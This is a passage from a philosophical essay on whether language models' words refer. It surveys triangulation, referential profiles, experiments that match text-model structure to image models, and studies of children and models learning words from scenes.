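Adding captioned photographs makes training sensitive to some differences in meaning but not others. If speakers of English\* used "dog" for teapots, they would write "dog" under pictures of teapots, and a model trained on those captioned pictures would have different weights. But if they used "dog" for undetached dog parts, their captions could be exactly like ours.

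### Borrowed intentions

Koch holds that training can replace the intention to continue other people's use of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general connection to a community doesn't determine which of the community's conventions for "bat" a particular use follows. They raise a similar problem for the view that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. If a famous boxer were the dominant source for "Muhammad", a language model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

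The credit-score case looks less damaging once we consider that the customer or the bank presumably supplied the name in the prompt, which provides a separate causal chain to the right Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something similar with "tall", whose meaning depends on whom we are comparing. They say the word is indeterminate in a model's output unless the output relies on an earlier prompt. A live camera could also link "that man" to the person in front of it.

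*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that the missing intentions might instead belong to the designers. An earlier draft, *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), treats giving true and relevant answers as the model's function in Millikan's sense. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, the designers' intention favours reading "bat" as the animal, because a claim about cricket bats would be false and irrelevant.

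Hattiangadi and Schoubye choose the same interpretation but regard it as a useful pretence. In their view, readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning they can still learn from. Neither account removes permutation indeterminacy, because permuted interpretations make the same sentences true. A robot's designers might intend, more specifically, that its label "dog" should apply to dogs. This would help with mislabelled foxes, but the label would only inherit whatever reference the designers' own word has.

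### Two observers and one banana

Donald Davidson thought a second observer could settle which cause a response is about. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, explains the idea with a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth. When he sees a banana and says "banana", both the banana and the light reaching his eyes cause him to speak. Davidson held that no fact about Robinson alone makes the word refer to the banana rather than the light.

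When Friday arrives, he and Robinson each respond to bananas in similar ways, and Friday finds Robinson's responses to them similar to one another. The banana affects both men, while the light that reaches Robinson's eyes affects only him. Lines connecting the two men and the banana form a triangle, so Davidson called the arrangement triangulation. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a passage in which Davidson compares it to teaching a word by pointing, except that the interaction gives the word its content instead of passing on a meaning that already exists.

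Davidson didn't expect triangulation to remove every kind of indeterminacy. Montminy notes that triangulation concerns only how far along the causal chain the referent lies and leaves open whether "banana" refers to bananas or undetached banana parts.

Montminy argues that triangulation doesn't settle which point in the causal chain a word refers to either. Robinson might say that his word refers to "the common cause" of his response and Friday's, but we could also interpret that phrase as referring to patterns of light. This objection resembles Putnam's "just more theory" argument, and Lewis's reply applies to it. If a word refers to what two observers' responses have in common, the shared cause can determine what the word refers to without either observer describing it.

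Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, raises a problem that this reply doesn't solve. When two people watch television on the same sofa, their experiences have many causes in common, including the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable box and ultimately the Big Bang. If their words referred to the nearest shared cause, they would be talking about the light. Ludwig also doubts that a second person is necessary, because someone alone can look at a table, turn away, look again and then touch it, and those encounters also have a common cause. This is close to Dretske's argument from several senses.

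Ludwig's example matters for models because people and models often look at the same recording. The table compares two cases. In the first, a person and a robot both see Rex in a garden. In the second, a human rater and a model both receive the same photograph of him.

| Possible referent | In the garden | With one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Rex | shared | shared |
| Light from Rex entering a camera | robot only | shared |
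| The image file | none shared | shared |
| Activity inside the network | robot only | model only |

The nearest shared cause listed in the table is Rex in the garden case and the image file in the photograph case. If triangulation favours the nearest shared cause, rating photographs gives us a reason to say that the model's "dog" refers to pictures, while dialogue beside a real dog gives us a reason to say that it refers to dogs.

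### Whether feedback or dialogue is enough

Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, defends a more demanding version of triangulation. She distinguishes two problems. The distance problem is whether a response is to the object or to a signal from it, and the aspect problem is which feature of the object the response concerns. Two animals that respond to the same object and to each other can solve the distance problem without having concepts. To solve the aspect problem, speakers must themselves distinguish what seems to be another case of the same thing from what really is one. Verheggen argues that they can do this because they can disagree about something they both see and resolve the disagreement without relying on either person's say-so, whereas someone who has always been alone has only their own judgment to go on.

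Training on human ratings falls short of this standard. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that language models have no direct access to the intentions behind communication. The rater and the model don't usually respond to each other while examining the same dog. The rater's verdict is also final, so if the rater calls a fox a dog, the model can't show that the rater is wrong.

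Dialogue with a robot could come closer to singling out a referent. Suppose a person calls an animal behind a hedge a dog, and the robot answers that it is a fox. They walk round the hedge and see the animal's tail, and the person agrees that it is a fox. On another day, the robot concedes after a closer look. Looking at the animal helps settle each dispute, which doesn't happen when a robot only asks which of three blocks someone wants.

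It is harder to say whether this would satisfy Verheggen. She says that we can't tell the story "from a purely detached third-person point of view", and she starts by assuming that the people who are triangulating have thoughts. She then tries to explain how those thoughts can have definite contents. Her argument therefore can't prove to a sceptic that the robot has thoughts, because the sceptic won't grant that assumption. Describing triangulation only in terms of causes avoids the assumption, but leaves several shared causes as possible referents.

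Even the claim that two observers respond in the same way can be doubtful. In *Externalisms*, Davidson reports a question that Warren Goldfarb raised about Saul Kripke's account of following a rule: if we can't tell when one speaker is going on in the same way as before, how can we tell when two speakers' responses are relevantly alike? A person and a robot may both have said "dog" in every case so far and still differ over the next animal.

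### Reference as a pattern of use

Rhee explains reference through an organised set of abilities, called a referential profile, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. A person who can refer to Paris can describe the city, distinguish it from other places, recognise it when it comes up in a different context, draw conclusions about it and accept correction. No two people have quite the same profile for Paris, but their profiles overlap enough for them to discuss the same city and correct each other about it.

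On this view, a language model can acquire a limited and derivative form of reference because human texts contain traces of how people use, contrast and correct words. Rhee's evidence includes an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's answers focused more on the bridge. This shows that the pattern influences what the model writes and isn't just a label the researchers chose, but not whether the pattern represents the bridge, a stage of the bridge or what people write about the bridge.

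Rhee's proposal still needs an account of what a profile is about. He describes the parts of a profile as converging on an entity or a domain, which leaves open which entity that is. People correct someone who calls a cat a dog, so correction helps determine how general a kind "dog" names. But nobody corrects someone for referring to dogs instead of dog-stages. Recognising Rex as the same dog that visited yesterday seems to favour the view that "dog" refers to lasting animals, but Quine's translator can again reinterpret "same".

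One could respond that reference requires no more precision than the practice of using a word provides. This response wouldn't give the word a unique referent. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière's dismissal of worries about determinacy, it justifies doing without one only where the choice between candidates makes no practical difference, as with dogs and dog-stages.

Correction could do more to single out a referent when sources conflict. Suppose a model has learned from text that foxes aren't dogs, but labels a photograph of a fox "dog". If it withdraws the label when someone points out the animal's features, and then labels similar photographs correctly, the use it learned from text has taken priority over its response to the image. A model that accepted every correction, whether true or false, would show no such priority. We can learn from Rhee's account what to look for in such cases, but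 not how much of the pattern a model must show before its word "dog" refers to dogs.

### The same tests applied to people

Critics of language models have to check whether their arguments also count against human speakers. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, makes this point about inferring that a model has no intentions from a description of how it processes tokens. We could describe a brain as neurons firing without mentioning intentions, yet people have them.

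Rhee also argues that a critic who accepts behaviour as evidence of reference in people, but rejects it for a model that performs equally well, has to explain why. We can't inspect what is in another person's mind when they say "Paris", so we infer from what they say and do that they are referring to the city. The critic might have a good explanation, because similar behaviour can have different causes, and what we use as evidence of reference may not be what makes a word refer.

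Montminy applies the same reasoning to triangulation. We naturally interpret Robinson as talking about bananas because we take ourselves to be talking about bananas. This interpretation matches his word with ours, but it can't show that his word has a determinate referent unless ours has one. Montminy accepts that the indeterminacy extends to everyone's words but denies that it prevents anyone from having thoughts.

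These comparisons don't show that models refer. The critic still has to name a difference between people and models, and several are available. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita's words come from concepts of things, while a model's come from statistics about tokens. Verheggen could point to a history of disputes that neither side settled by decree, and Cojocariu points to experience. A robot that learned through shared activity might have such a history, and some of its internal states might track things rather than tokens. But none of these differences would explain why a person's "dog" refers to dogs rather than to dog-stages while a model's does not.

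## Experiments that match text-trained models with image-trained models

Part of Rhee's referential profile is knowing how a word relates to other words. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, that is, from how a system's internal state for that word relates to its other internal states. People can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and they would recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text carries information about these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as only one optional part of a word's role, so a text-only model could have much of the meaning of "dog" without any contact with dogs.

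A word could have meaning in this sense and still lack a determinate referent. But Piantadosi and Hill also make the stronger claim that "possessing the appropriate relationships allows you to determine the reference". An example they take from the philosopher Ned Block shows how this might fail. Most people know little about what force, mass and acceleration ultimately are, but they understand the terms partly through the equation *f* = *m* · *a*. If we swap "mass" and "acceleration", the equation is still true, so it isn't enough to identify which quantity is which. We need a further relation, such as the one between acceleration and velocity, to distinguish them.

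Researchers can test whether language contains enough relations to break such ties. They check whether words in a model trained on text are related to one another in the same way as the corresponding pictures in a model trained on images.

### Finding the pairing that fits best

The method starts with two tables of distances. One gives the distance between the language model's vectors for every two words. The other gives the distance between the vision model's average vectors for every two groups of pictures. An algorithm then looks for the permutation, a one-to-one pairing of words with picture groups, that makes the two tables agree best. Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the distance between words *i* and *j*, let *V*ₐᵦ be the distance between picture groups *a* and *b*, and let π(*i*) be the group paired with word *i*. A common measure of disagreement, which counts each pair of words once, is

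*D*(π) = Σ (*W*ᵢⱼ − *V*π₍ᵢ₎π₍ⱼ₎)².

Suppose "dog" is 2 units from "cat" and 9 from "aeroplane", and "cat" is 8 from "aeroplane". Group A contains pictures of dogs, group B pictures of cats, and group C pictures of aeroplanes, but the algorithm receives only the distances between the groups: 3 between A and B, 9 between A and C, and 7 between B and C. There are six ways to pair the three words with the three groups.

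| "dog" | "cat" | "aeroplane" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 2 |
| B | A | C | 6 |
| C | B | A | 50 |
| B | C | A | 62 |
| C | A | B | 78 |
| A | C | B | 86 |

The correct pairing has the lowest score, (2 − 3)² + (9 − 9)² + (8 − 7)² = 2. The distances identify the aeroplanes easily, since every pairing that gets them wrong scores at least 50, but they only just separate dogs from cats. If "dog" were 8 units from "aeroplane", as "cat" is, the first two rows would both score 3 and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them.

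Compass directions show how a symmetric structure can produce more ties. If we know only that north, east, south and west form a ring in that order, 8 of the 24 ways to match the names with the actual directions fit equally well, because we can turn the ring to four positions and flip it in each. Showing someone which way is north leaves two possible matches. Also showing them east leaves only the correct one, but showing them south instead doesn't help, because both remaining matches already have south right.

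Goldstone and Rogosky studied the effect of such outside help in *Using Relations to Translate Across Conceptual Systems* (2002). Their program, ABSURDIST, matched the concepts of two systems using the similarities within each system. In their simulations, these similarities could be enough, but information from outside the systems also reinforced them, and vice versa. As in the compass example, each match supplied from outside limits the possible matches for related concepts, so an example of one word can help determine what another word matches.

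### Starting from a few examples

Early studies found that text-only models learn some of the structure of perception. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared several models' vectors for colour words with the positions of colour samples in CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

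Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked how few examples a model needs to connect such a structure to something new. They wrote out small grid worlds as text and put solved examples in the prompt. For instance, they gave a model examples of "left" and tested whether it could use "right" in a similar grid. Small models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, handled some concepts that the prompt gave no examples of. Piantadosi and Hill take this as a sign that such models already have the right relations among concepts. But the grids were text, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could do the same with input from a camera.

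Other researchers used real images and a linear map, which can rotate, stretch or flatten an arrangement of vectors but can't rearrange it arbitrarily. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2023), Merullo and colleagues trained such a map to turn an image network's output into input for a language model, without changing either network. The language model could then describe pictures. It received information about properties such as an animal's size from all three image networks they tried, but it distinguished kinds such as hippos and elephants better when the image network's training had involved language. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), Li, Søgaard and colleagues found a partial match between four families of language models and three kinds of vision model. The match depended partly on how common a word was and how many meanings it had.

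These maps work only because the two arrangements are already somewhat alike. But the researchers fitted the maps to pictures that people had paired with words, so the results don't show whether the structure of language alone could have produced the pairing.

### Matching without any examples

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tried to match words to images without any paired examples. They tested more than 30 vision models and 27 language models, beginning with two image collections that have the same ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and dogs. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten words with ten classes, and a random pairing gets one word right on average. Most of the vision models did better, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels, did best. In two of the main comparisons,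 its accuracy was 80 per cent on one collection and 100 per cent on the other.

The results sometimes varied widely with the pictures sampled. In another comparison on the first collection, DINOv2 averaged 69.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across random samples. Two faster algorithms found fairly good pairings but never the best one, and they got only 34 and 38 per cent of the words right in a test where the best pairing was entirely correct. So if reference depended on structural match, a rough match would not be enough to settle what words refer to.

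People had also helped by sorting the pictures into ten classes before the matching began. When Schnaus and colleagues let an algorithm group the pictures instead, the best combination of models labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. That is well above the 10 per cent expected by chance, even though nobody had told the system which pictures were of dogs or even which pictures belonged together. But people had chosen a collection with exactly ten kinds of thing and supplied the ten words.

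For larger problems, the team drew sets of classes from two collections of 100 classes each. They used the correct pairing to choose sets whose word distances and picture distances agreed well. Their method could match such sets accurately, especially those with fewer than 40 classes, but accuracy fell as the sets grew. The experiment therefore shows that some favourable sets exist, but not that the method would work on an arbitrary vocabulary. CLIP did best at most set sizes, but it had learned from captioned pictures, so its success is weaker evidence about what language and vision share when a model learns each separately.

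Schnaus and colleagues say that existing models don't allow us to match arbitrary sets of concepts. Symmetries can leave several equally good pairings, and some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no clear counterpart in images. The algorithm would still match "freedom of speech" with a group of images, because it pairs every word with a group.

### Are the two structures becoming more alike?

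Blind matching should become easier if better models come to share more structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of reality. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

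The scores were low in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with one pair of models and got 0.135, which means that the two models shared, on average, fewer than 1.5 of the 10 neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01.

Other measures of similarity compare the distances between all the items, not just the lists of neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many of these measures give large networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. Longer vectors produce more accidental similarity, and networks with more layers give researchers more chances to pick a pair that is similar by chance. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of models, the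 correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and one common distance-based measure from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are increasingly similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. They connected all the items in each model's space by the shortest possible network of links and found that better models also shared more of these links. Like Gröger's team, they found much less agreement about distances. When they required the lengths of the links to match fairly closely, the score fell to less than 6 per cent of its original value. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*,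 calculated that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also showed that Gröger's correction can remove or reverse a trend, and they regard convergence of the overall structure as an open question.

This dispute affects blind matching less than one might expect. Schnaus and colleagues matched about 70 and 79 per cent of the words in their two ten-class collections using distances, and 59 and 70 per cent using shared neighbours. Shared neighbours can therefore be enough to match a few broad categories better than chance.

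Text-trained and image-trained models agree less on fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, so that every item had much closer neighbours. The overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance for a collection that size, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. The two kinds of model can pick different neighbours that are both sensible. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the nearest image to a picture of a car might be another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might name the same model of car in any pose. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew.

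Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, which might supply the missing detail. They found that agreement rose with caption length at first but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They infer that missing information isn't the whole explanation and that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently.

They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to poor captions. The correlation between agreement and a language model's score on a broad test of knowledge was 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people, but 0.26 and not statistically significant with short machine-written captions. Better captions also raised the highest overlap between images and text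 above 0.3. But two models of the same kind reached about 0.5, so Herbst and colleagues still describe the shared structure as partial.

These results suggest that perceptual examples help most with fine distinctions. The structure of language may be enough to match "dog" with pictures of dogs when the alternatives are aeroplanes and ships. It is less likely to be enough to distinguish "beagle" from "basset hound", or to identify which cars belong to a particular make, so a few labelled pictures would help more in those cases.

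### What the best match leaves open

A unique best pairing of ten words with ten picture groups rules out the other 3,628,799 possible pairings. This reduces permutation indeterminacy if a word's referent depends on the match, but only among the ten candidates that the researchers supplied. The experiments did not test the earlier permutation, which replaced each dog with the light it reflects. If we replace the animals in every group with the light they reflect, the vectors and the distances between them don't change, so the new interpretation fits exactly as well as the old one.

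The choice of candidates also matters for level-of-kind indeterminacy. The ten-class collections contain a group for dogs but none for mammals or beagles, so the algorithm can't match "dog" to either. A test with overlapping groups could provide evidence about how general a kind the word names. But no choice of groups would settle individuation indeterminacy this way, because the table of distances is the same whether we take "dog" to apply to dogs, dog parts or dog-stages.

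All of these experiments match one model's vectors with another's, not with animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding therefore applies here, since something must still explain why the vision model's vectors are about dogs. Newman's objection applies too, since the researchers chose which relation to compare. When an outside algorithm finds the match, the text-only model's weights don't change, so on a theory of function its states gain no new function. A defender of Søgaard's view could answer that the structural match existed before anyone looked for it.

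Causal-chain indeterminacy also remains, and one of Schnaus and colleagues' control tests makes it harder to dismiss. As they gradually shuffled the correct pairing of images and captions, agreement between the two sets of distances fell steadily. Agreement was lower but still fell steadily when they replaced the trained vision model with an untrained network, and even when they compared raw pixel values. They suggest that photographs of related things often look alike overall, as when many animals appear against green landscapes. Some of the structure that images share with language is therefore present in the pixels before any network has learned to recognise a dog.

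## Experiments on learning words from scenes

The matching experiments kept words and pictures apart until an algorithm paired them. Children, by contrast, often hear a word while looking at the thing it names. But any scene fits many possible meanings of a word, and psychologists have long studied how learners choose among them. Researchers have since adapted some of the psychologists' experiments to test models.

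### Guessing words from silent video

In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) measured how much a scene reveals about a word's meaning by giving adults the child's task. They filmed four mothers playing with toddlers, removed the sound, and inserted a beep wherever a mother had said the target word. Each of 84 students tried to guess eight nouns and eight verbs, knowing which were which. They heard six beeps for each word, wrote down a guess after each one, and then gave a final answer.

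The students' final answers were right for 45 per cent of the nouns but only 15 per cent of the verbs, although all the words were among the most common in the mothers' speech. Extra scenes often helped. Of the 28 students given "nose", nine first guessed "elephant", but 19 had the right word by the end.

Some guesses were hard to score as right or wrong. One mother said "elephant" when talking about a puppet. A student who guessed "ball" had picked the wrong object, but "toy" and "puppet" are other descriptions of the right one, and "trunk" names a part of it. When Gillette and colleagues accepted any answer about the right object or event, even "trunk", scores rose only slightly. Most wrong answers therefore came from picking the wrong object or event, and relatively few from choosing the wrong kind or naming a part.

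Extra scenes also had the harmful effect of making students guess very general words more often. By the end, "toy" made up 10.6 per cent of the wrong answers for nouns, and "look" made up 14.8 per cent of the wrong answers for verbs.

We can see why by treating the task as one of elimination. Let *C*(*s*) be the set of meanings that fit a scene *s*. A learner who hears a word in *n* scenes and keeps only the meanings that fit all of them is left with

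*C*(*s*₁) ∩ *C*(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ *C*(*s*ₙ).

Like any added constraint, a new scene can only remove meanings. But if every scene contains a dog, every scene also contains a mammal and a thing, so elimination can't remove "mammal" or "thing" while "dog" remains. If the mother then mentions a dog that is out of sight, elimination removes "dog" and may leave only "thing".

Text can distinguish some verb meanings that video can't. "John gives the hat to Mary" and "Mary gets the hat from John" describe the same event, so no video of it shows which verb the speaker used, but the grammar of the sentence helps. In a further experiment by Gillette and colleagues, some students saw only the grammatical structure of the mothers' sentences, with nonsense words in place of the nouns and verbs. They identified more verbs than students who had both the silent videos and a list of the nouns that accompanied each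 verb. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* argues that language models trained only on text also learn verbs from sentence structure.

### Whether learners compare scenes

One-year-olds can work out which word goes with which object from several scenes. In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) taught six invented words to 55 infants aged about 12 or 14 months. The training consisted of 30 slides and lasted less than four minutes. Each slide showed two coloured shapes while a voice said two words, and nothing indicated which word went with which shape, but each word always came with the same shape throughout the training.

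Smith and Yu then showed the infants two shapes at a time and played one word. Of the 55 infants, 46 looked longer, on average, at the correct shapes, and each age group did so reliably for four of the six words. But this doesn't show what the infants thought the words meant, because each shape had its own bright colour. An infant who took "bosa" to name a colour would have looked at the same place as one who took it to name a shape.

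Homes are also far more cluttered than these slides. Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, showed 37 adults a selection of 288 silent 40-second clips of parents and infants. At least half the viewers guessed the word correctly in only 7 per cent of the clips, none of which was for a verb. In 90 per cent of the clips, fewer than a third did.

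The team then tested whether people remember scenes and compare them with later ones. A new group of 64 adults saw five clips for each word, mixed with clips for other words. Most of the adults saw one informative clip per word. When that clip came first, 66 per cent of guesses were right straight after it and 37 per cent were right at the end. When it came third or last, only about 10 per cent were right at the end, although the clips were the same. If people had compared all five scenes, they should have done equally well whatever the order.

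Medina and colleagues conclude that learners form a single guess and keep it unless a later scene contradicts it. Early wrong guesses seem to interfere with better ones. Of the people who had a break of one to three days before an informative last clip, 47 per cent guessed correctly after seeing it, compared with 22 per cent of those who had no break.

Researchers still disagree about how infants learn words. In a later review, *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, Smith, Suanda and Yu identify gaps in the evidence for their own account. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* suggests that an infant may first link a word to whatever object looks largest, and may need later scenes to correct the link if it is wrong. The rival accounts disagree about what learners remember, but on both, a later scene helps only if it fits some possible meanings and not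 others.

### What the learner contributes

Because a scene is compatible with many meanings for a new word, psychologists have looked for biases that lead children to favor some meanings over others. Ellen Markman proposed that children expect a new word to name a whole object, not a part or a substance. She also proposed that they expect the word to apply to things of the same kind, and each object to have only one name. The expectation about kinds seems to be specific to words. Bloom points out in *Possible names* that children sorting objects will put a dog with a bone, but when they hear a new word for the dog, they look for another dog.

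Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) investigated where the expectation about whole objects comes from in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*. Quine had suggested that children learn to distinguish objects from substances by learning the grammar of words such as "a", "some" and "another". If so, children who haven't mastered that grammar should extend a new word by overall resemblance, whether it names an object or a substance.

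The experimenters showed 24 two-year-olds an unfamiliar object, such as a metal plumbing fixture, and said "This is my blicket." They then asked the child to choose between a plastic fixture of the same shape and some pieces of metal. In other trials, they named an unfamiliar substance, such as hair gel arranged in a certain shape, and asked the child to choose between a different substance in the same shape and the original substance in a new shape.

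When the wording gave no grammatical clue, the children chose the matching object 93 per cent of the time. With substances, they tended to ignore the arrangement and choose the same stuff, though less consistently. Children who heard helpful grammar, such as "some stad", still chose by arrangement 38 per cent of the time. The children's own mastery of the grammar made no difference. Soja and colleagues conclude that children distinguish objects from substances before they learn the grammar that marks the distinction.

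This is good evidence against Quine's account of how children learn, but it doesn't answer his argument about reference. Suppose a child took "blicket" to apply to undetached parts of such fixtures. The child would choose the plastic fixture, because it contains many such parts and the loose pieces of metal are no longer attached to anything. A child who took the word to apply to whole fixtures would make the same choice. The experiment rules out "metal" as the meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the word refers to whole fixtures or to their undetached parts.

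Shape also guides how children extend names for solid objects. In *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) accept Landau, Smith and Jones's evidence that three-year-olds extend names this way, but dispute what it shows. In their 1991 paper, they objected that a child who relied on shape alone would call a clock-shaped pile of ashes a "clock" and would not use the word for clocks that aren't round. Shape may be a clue to an object's kind without being what the word means. A test that includes both clock-shaped ashes and square clocks can help show whether shape is the word's meaning or only a clue to the object's kind.

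Mutual exclusivity, the expectation that each object has only one name, helps children interpret a new word when the scene contains something familiar. If a child who knows the word "car" sees a car and an unfamiliar gadget and hears "dax", the gadget is the better guess. *The development of a word learning strategy* (Halberda, 2003) found that 17-month-olds looked towards the new object in such a test. The 14-month-olds looked more at the familiar one, so children apparently don't have this strategy when they learn their first words.

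Children can also overcome their preference for whole objects. *Relations Among Word Meanings* cites evidence that they sometimes take a new word to name a salient part of an object, or things in a certain phase of life, as "baby" does. A word for a fin or a puppy doesn't apply in all the same situations as "fish" or "dog", so other people's use of the word can confirm the child's guess.

Grammar can help settle whether a word names an individual. Soja and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17-month-old girls heard a word for a doll. If they heard "Dax", they used it only for that doll, but if they heard "a dax", they also used it for similar dolls. Soja and colleagues add that the girls might instead have required a closer resemblance for "Dax" than for "a dax".

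A learner can also narrow down how general a kind a word names without hearing anyone correct a mistake. Suppose a park contains 10 dogs and 30 other mammals. A teacher picks three animals at random from those that "blick" applies to, putting each one back before picking the next, and all three are dogs. If "blick" means "dog", all three were certain to be dogs. If it means "mammal", the probability of picking three dogs was (10/40)³ = 1/64. The examples fit both meanings, but they are stronger evidence for "dog".

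Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, found that preschoolers and adults narrow a word's meaning in roughly this way when a teacher who knows the word chooses the examples. They narrowed it much less when they chose the examples themselves. This reasoning avoids the drift towards "toy" and "thing", but it relies on information about how someone chose the examples, which the images alone may not provide. It also doesn't rule out that the word means undetached dog parts, because three dogs would be equally likely examples of that meaning.

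### Models that learn names from scenes

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), Felix Hill and colleagues built a virtual agent that could learn an object's name from one exposure. The agent moved around simulated rooms and was trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions. In each episode it came across unfamiliar objects and received sentences such as "This is a dax". It then had to carry out an instruction such as "Put the dax on the bed". The agent had learned "put" and "bed" slowly over many episodes, but it linked "dax" to an object within one, using a memory that stored what it saw together with the accompanying words.

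Under some training conditions, the agent also applied a new name to other objects of the same category. A single exposure doesn't show how far to extend a name, so the agent's training and design must have determined that. This resembles the human results, except that the experimenters could choose the agent's training. The task also tested more than labelling, since the agent had to find the named object again and move it. But the objects existed only in a simulation, so the agent's success leaves the same doubt about what its states track as Othello-GPT's did.

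In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a contrastive model, similar in design to CLIP but much smaller, on 61 hours of video from a child's head-mounted camera and transcripts of what people said. The child had worn the camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the same child's recordings. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25 per cent. On pictures of isolated objects from outside the recordings, its accuracy fell to about 35 per cent.

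In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) extended the work to three children and over 500 hours of video, using software to transcribe the speech. Models trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with pictures, though what they learned varied with the child. These results suggest that comparing scenes can be enough to learn some names without built-in expectations about objects. The four-picture test doesn't show how precisely the models learned the words, because a model that had learned "ball" as "round thing" would still pass if the other pictures showed a car, a cat and some stairs.

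Other researchers have tested whether current models have the biases that children show. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The models relied on shape more than their image networks did alone, but less than people do. Instructions in the prompt could also change how much the models relied on each. The test used familiar categories, though, and a model might use different clues to extend a new word.

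*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) showed vision-language models scenes containing familiar and unfamiliar objects and asked them to locate an object named by a made-up word, as in "Where is the 'dax'?" The models showed only a weak tendency towards mutual exclusivity, the assumption that a new word refers to an unfamiliar object. When a scene contained several unfamiliar objects, the models had some success in using descriptions of where the dax was, such as which object stood in front of it.

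By contrast, researchers had already found the bias in models that learn from spoken words paired with pictures. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) reports that the bias is generally weaker in models trained on two languages, which makes sense because someone who learns two languages often meets two names for one thing. This result suggests that the bias depends on what a model has learned, not just on whether it receives images.

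A similar test could show whether a model extends a new word to whole objects or to their parts. After hearing the word for a fish with a prominent fin, the model might have to choose between another fish with no such fin and a detached fin of the same shape.

### Wolves and snow

A learner may also learn something that nobody meant to teach. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier on 20 pictures to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately chose pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new pictures, the classifier tended to answer "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there wasn't.

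To find out whether people would notice if a classifier was relying on snow, the researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 students with training in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had most affected the answer, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

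Demichelis, in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; his English translation 2026), interprets the case as an example of Quine's problem. In his view, the classifier is in the position of the linguist who hears "gavagai", because nothing in its training shows whether "wolf" names the animal or the snow. He gives the similar example of an image network that added a human arm when asked for a dumbbell, because an arm was holding every dumbbell in its training pictures.

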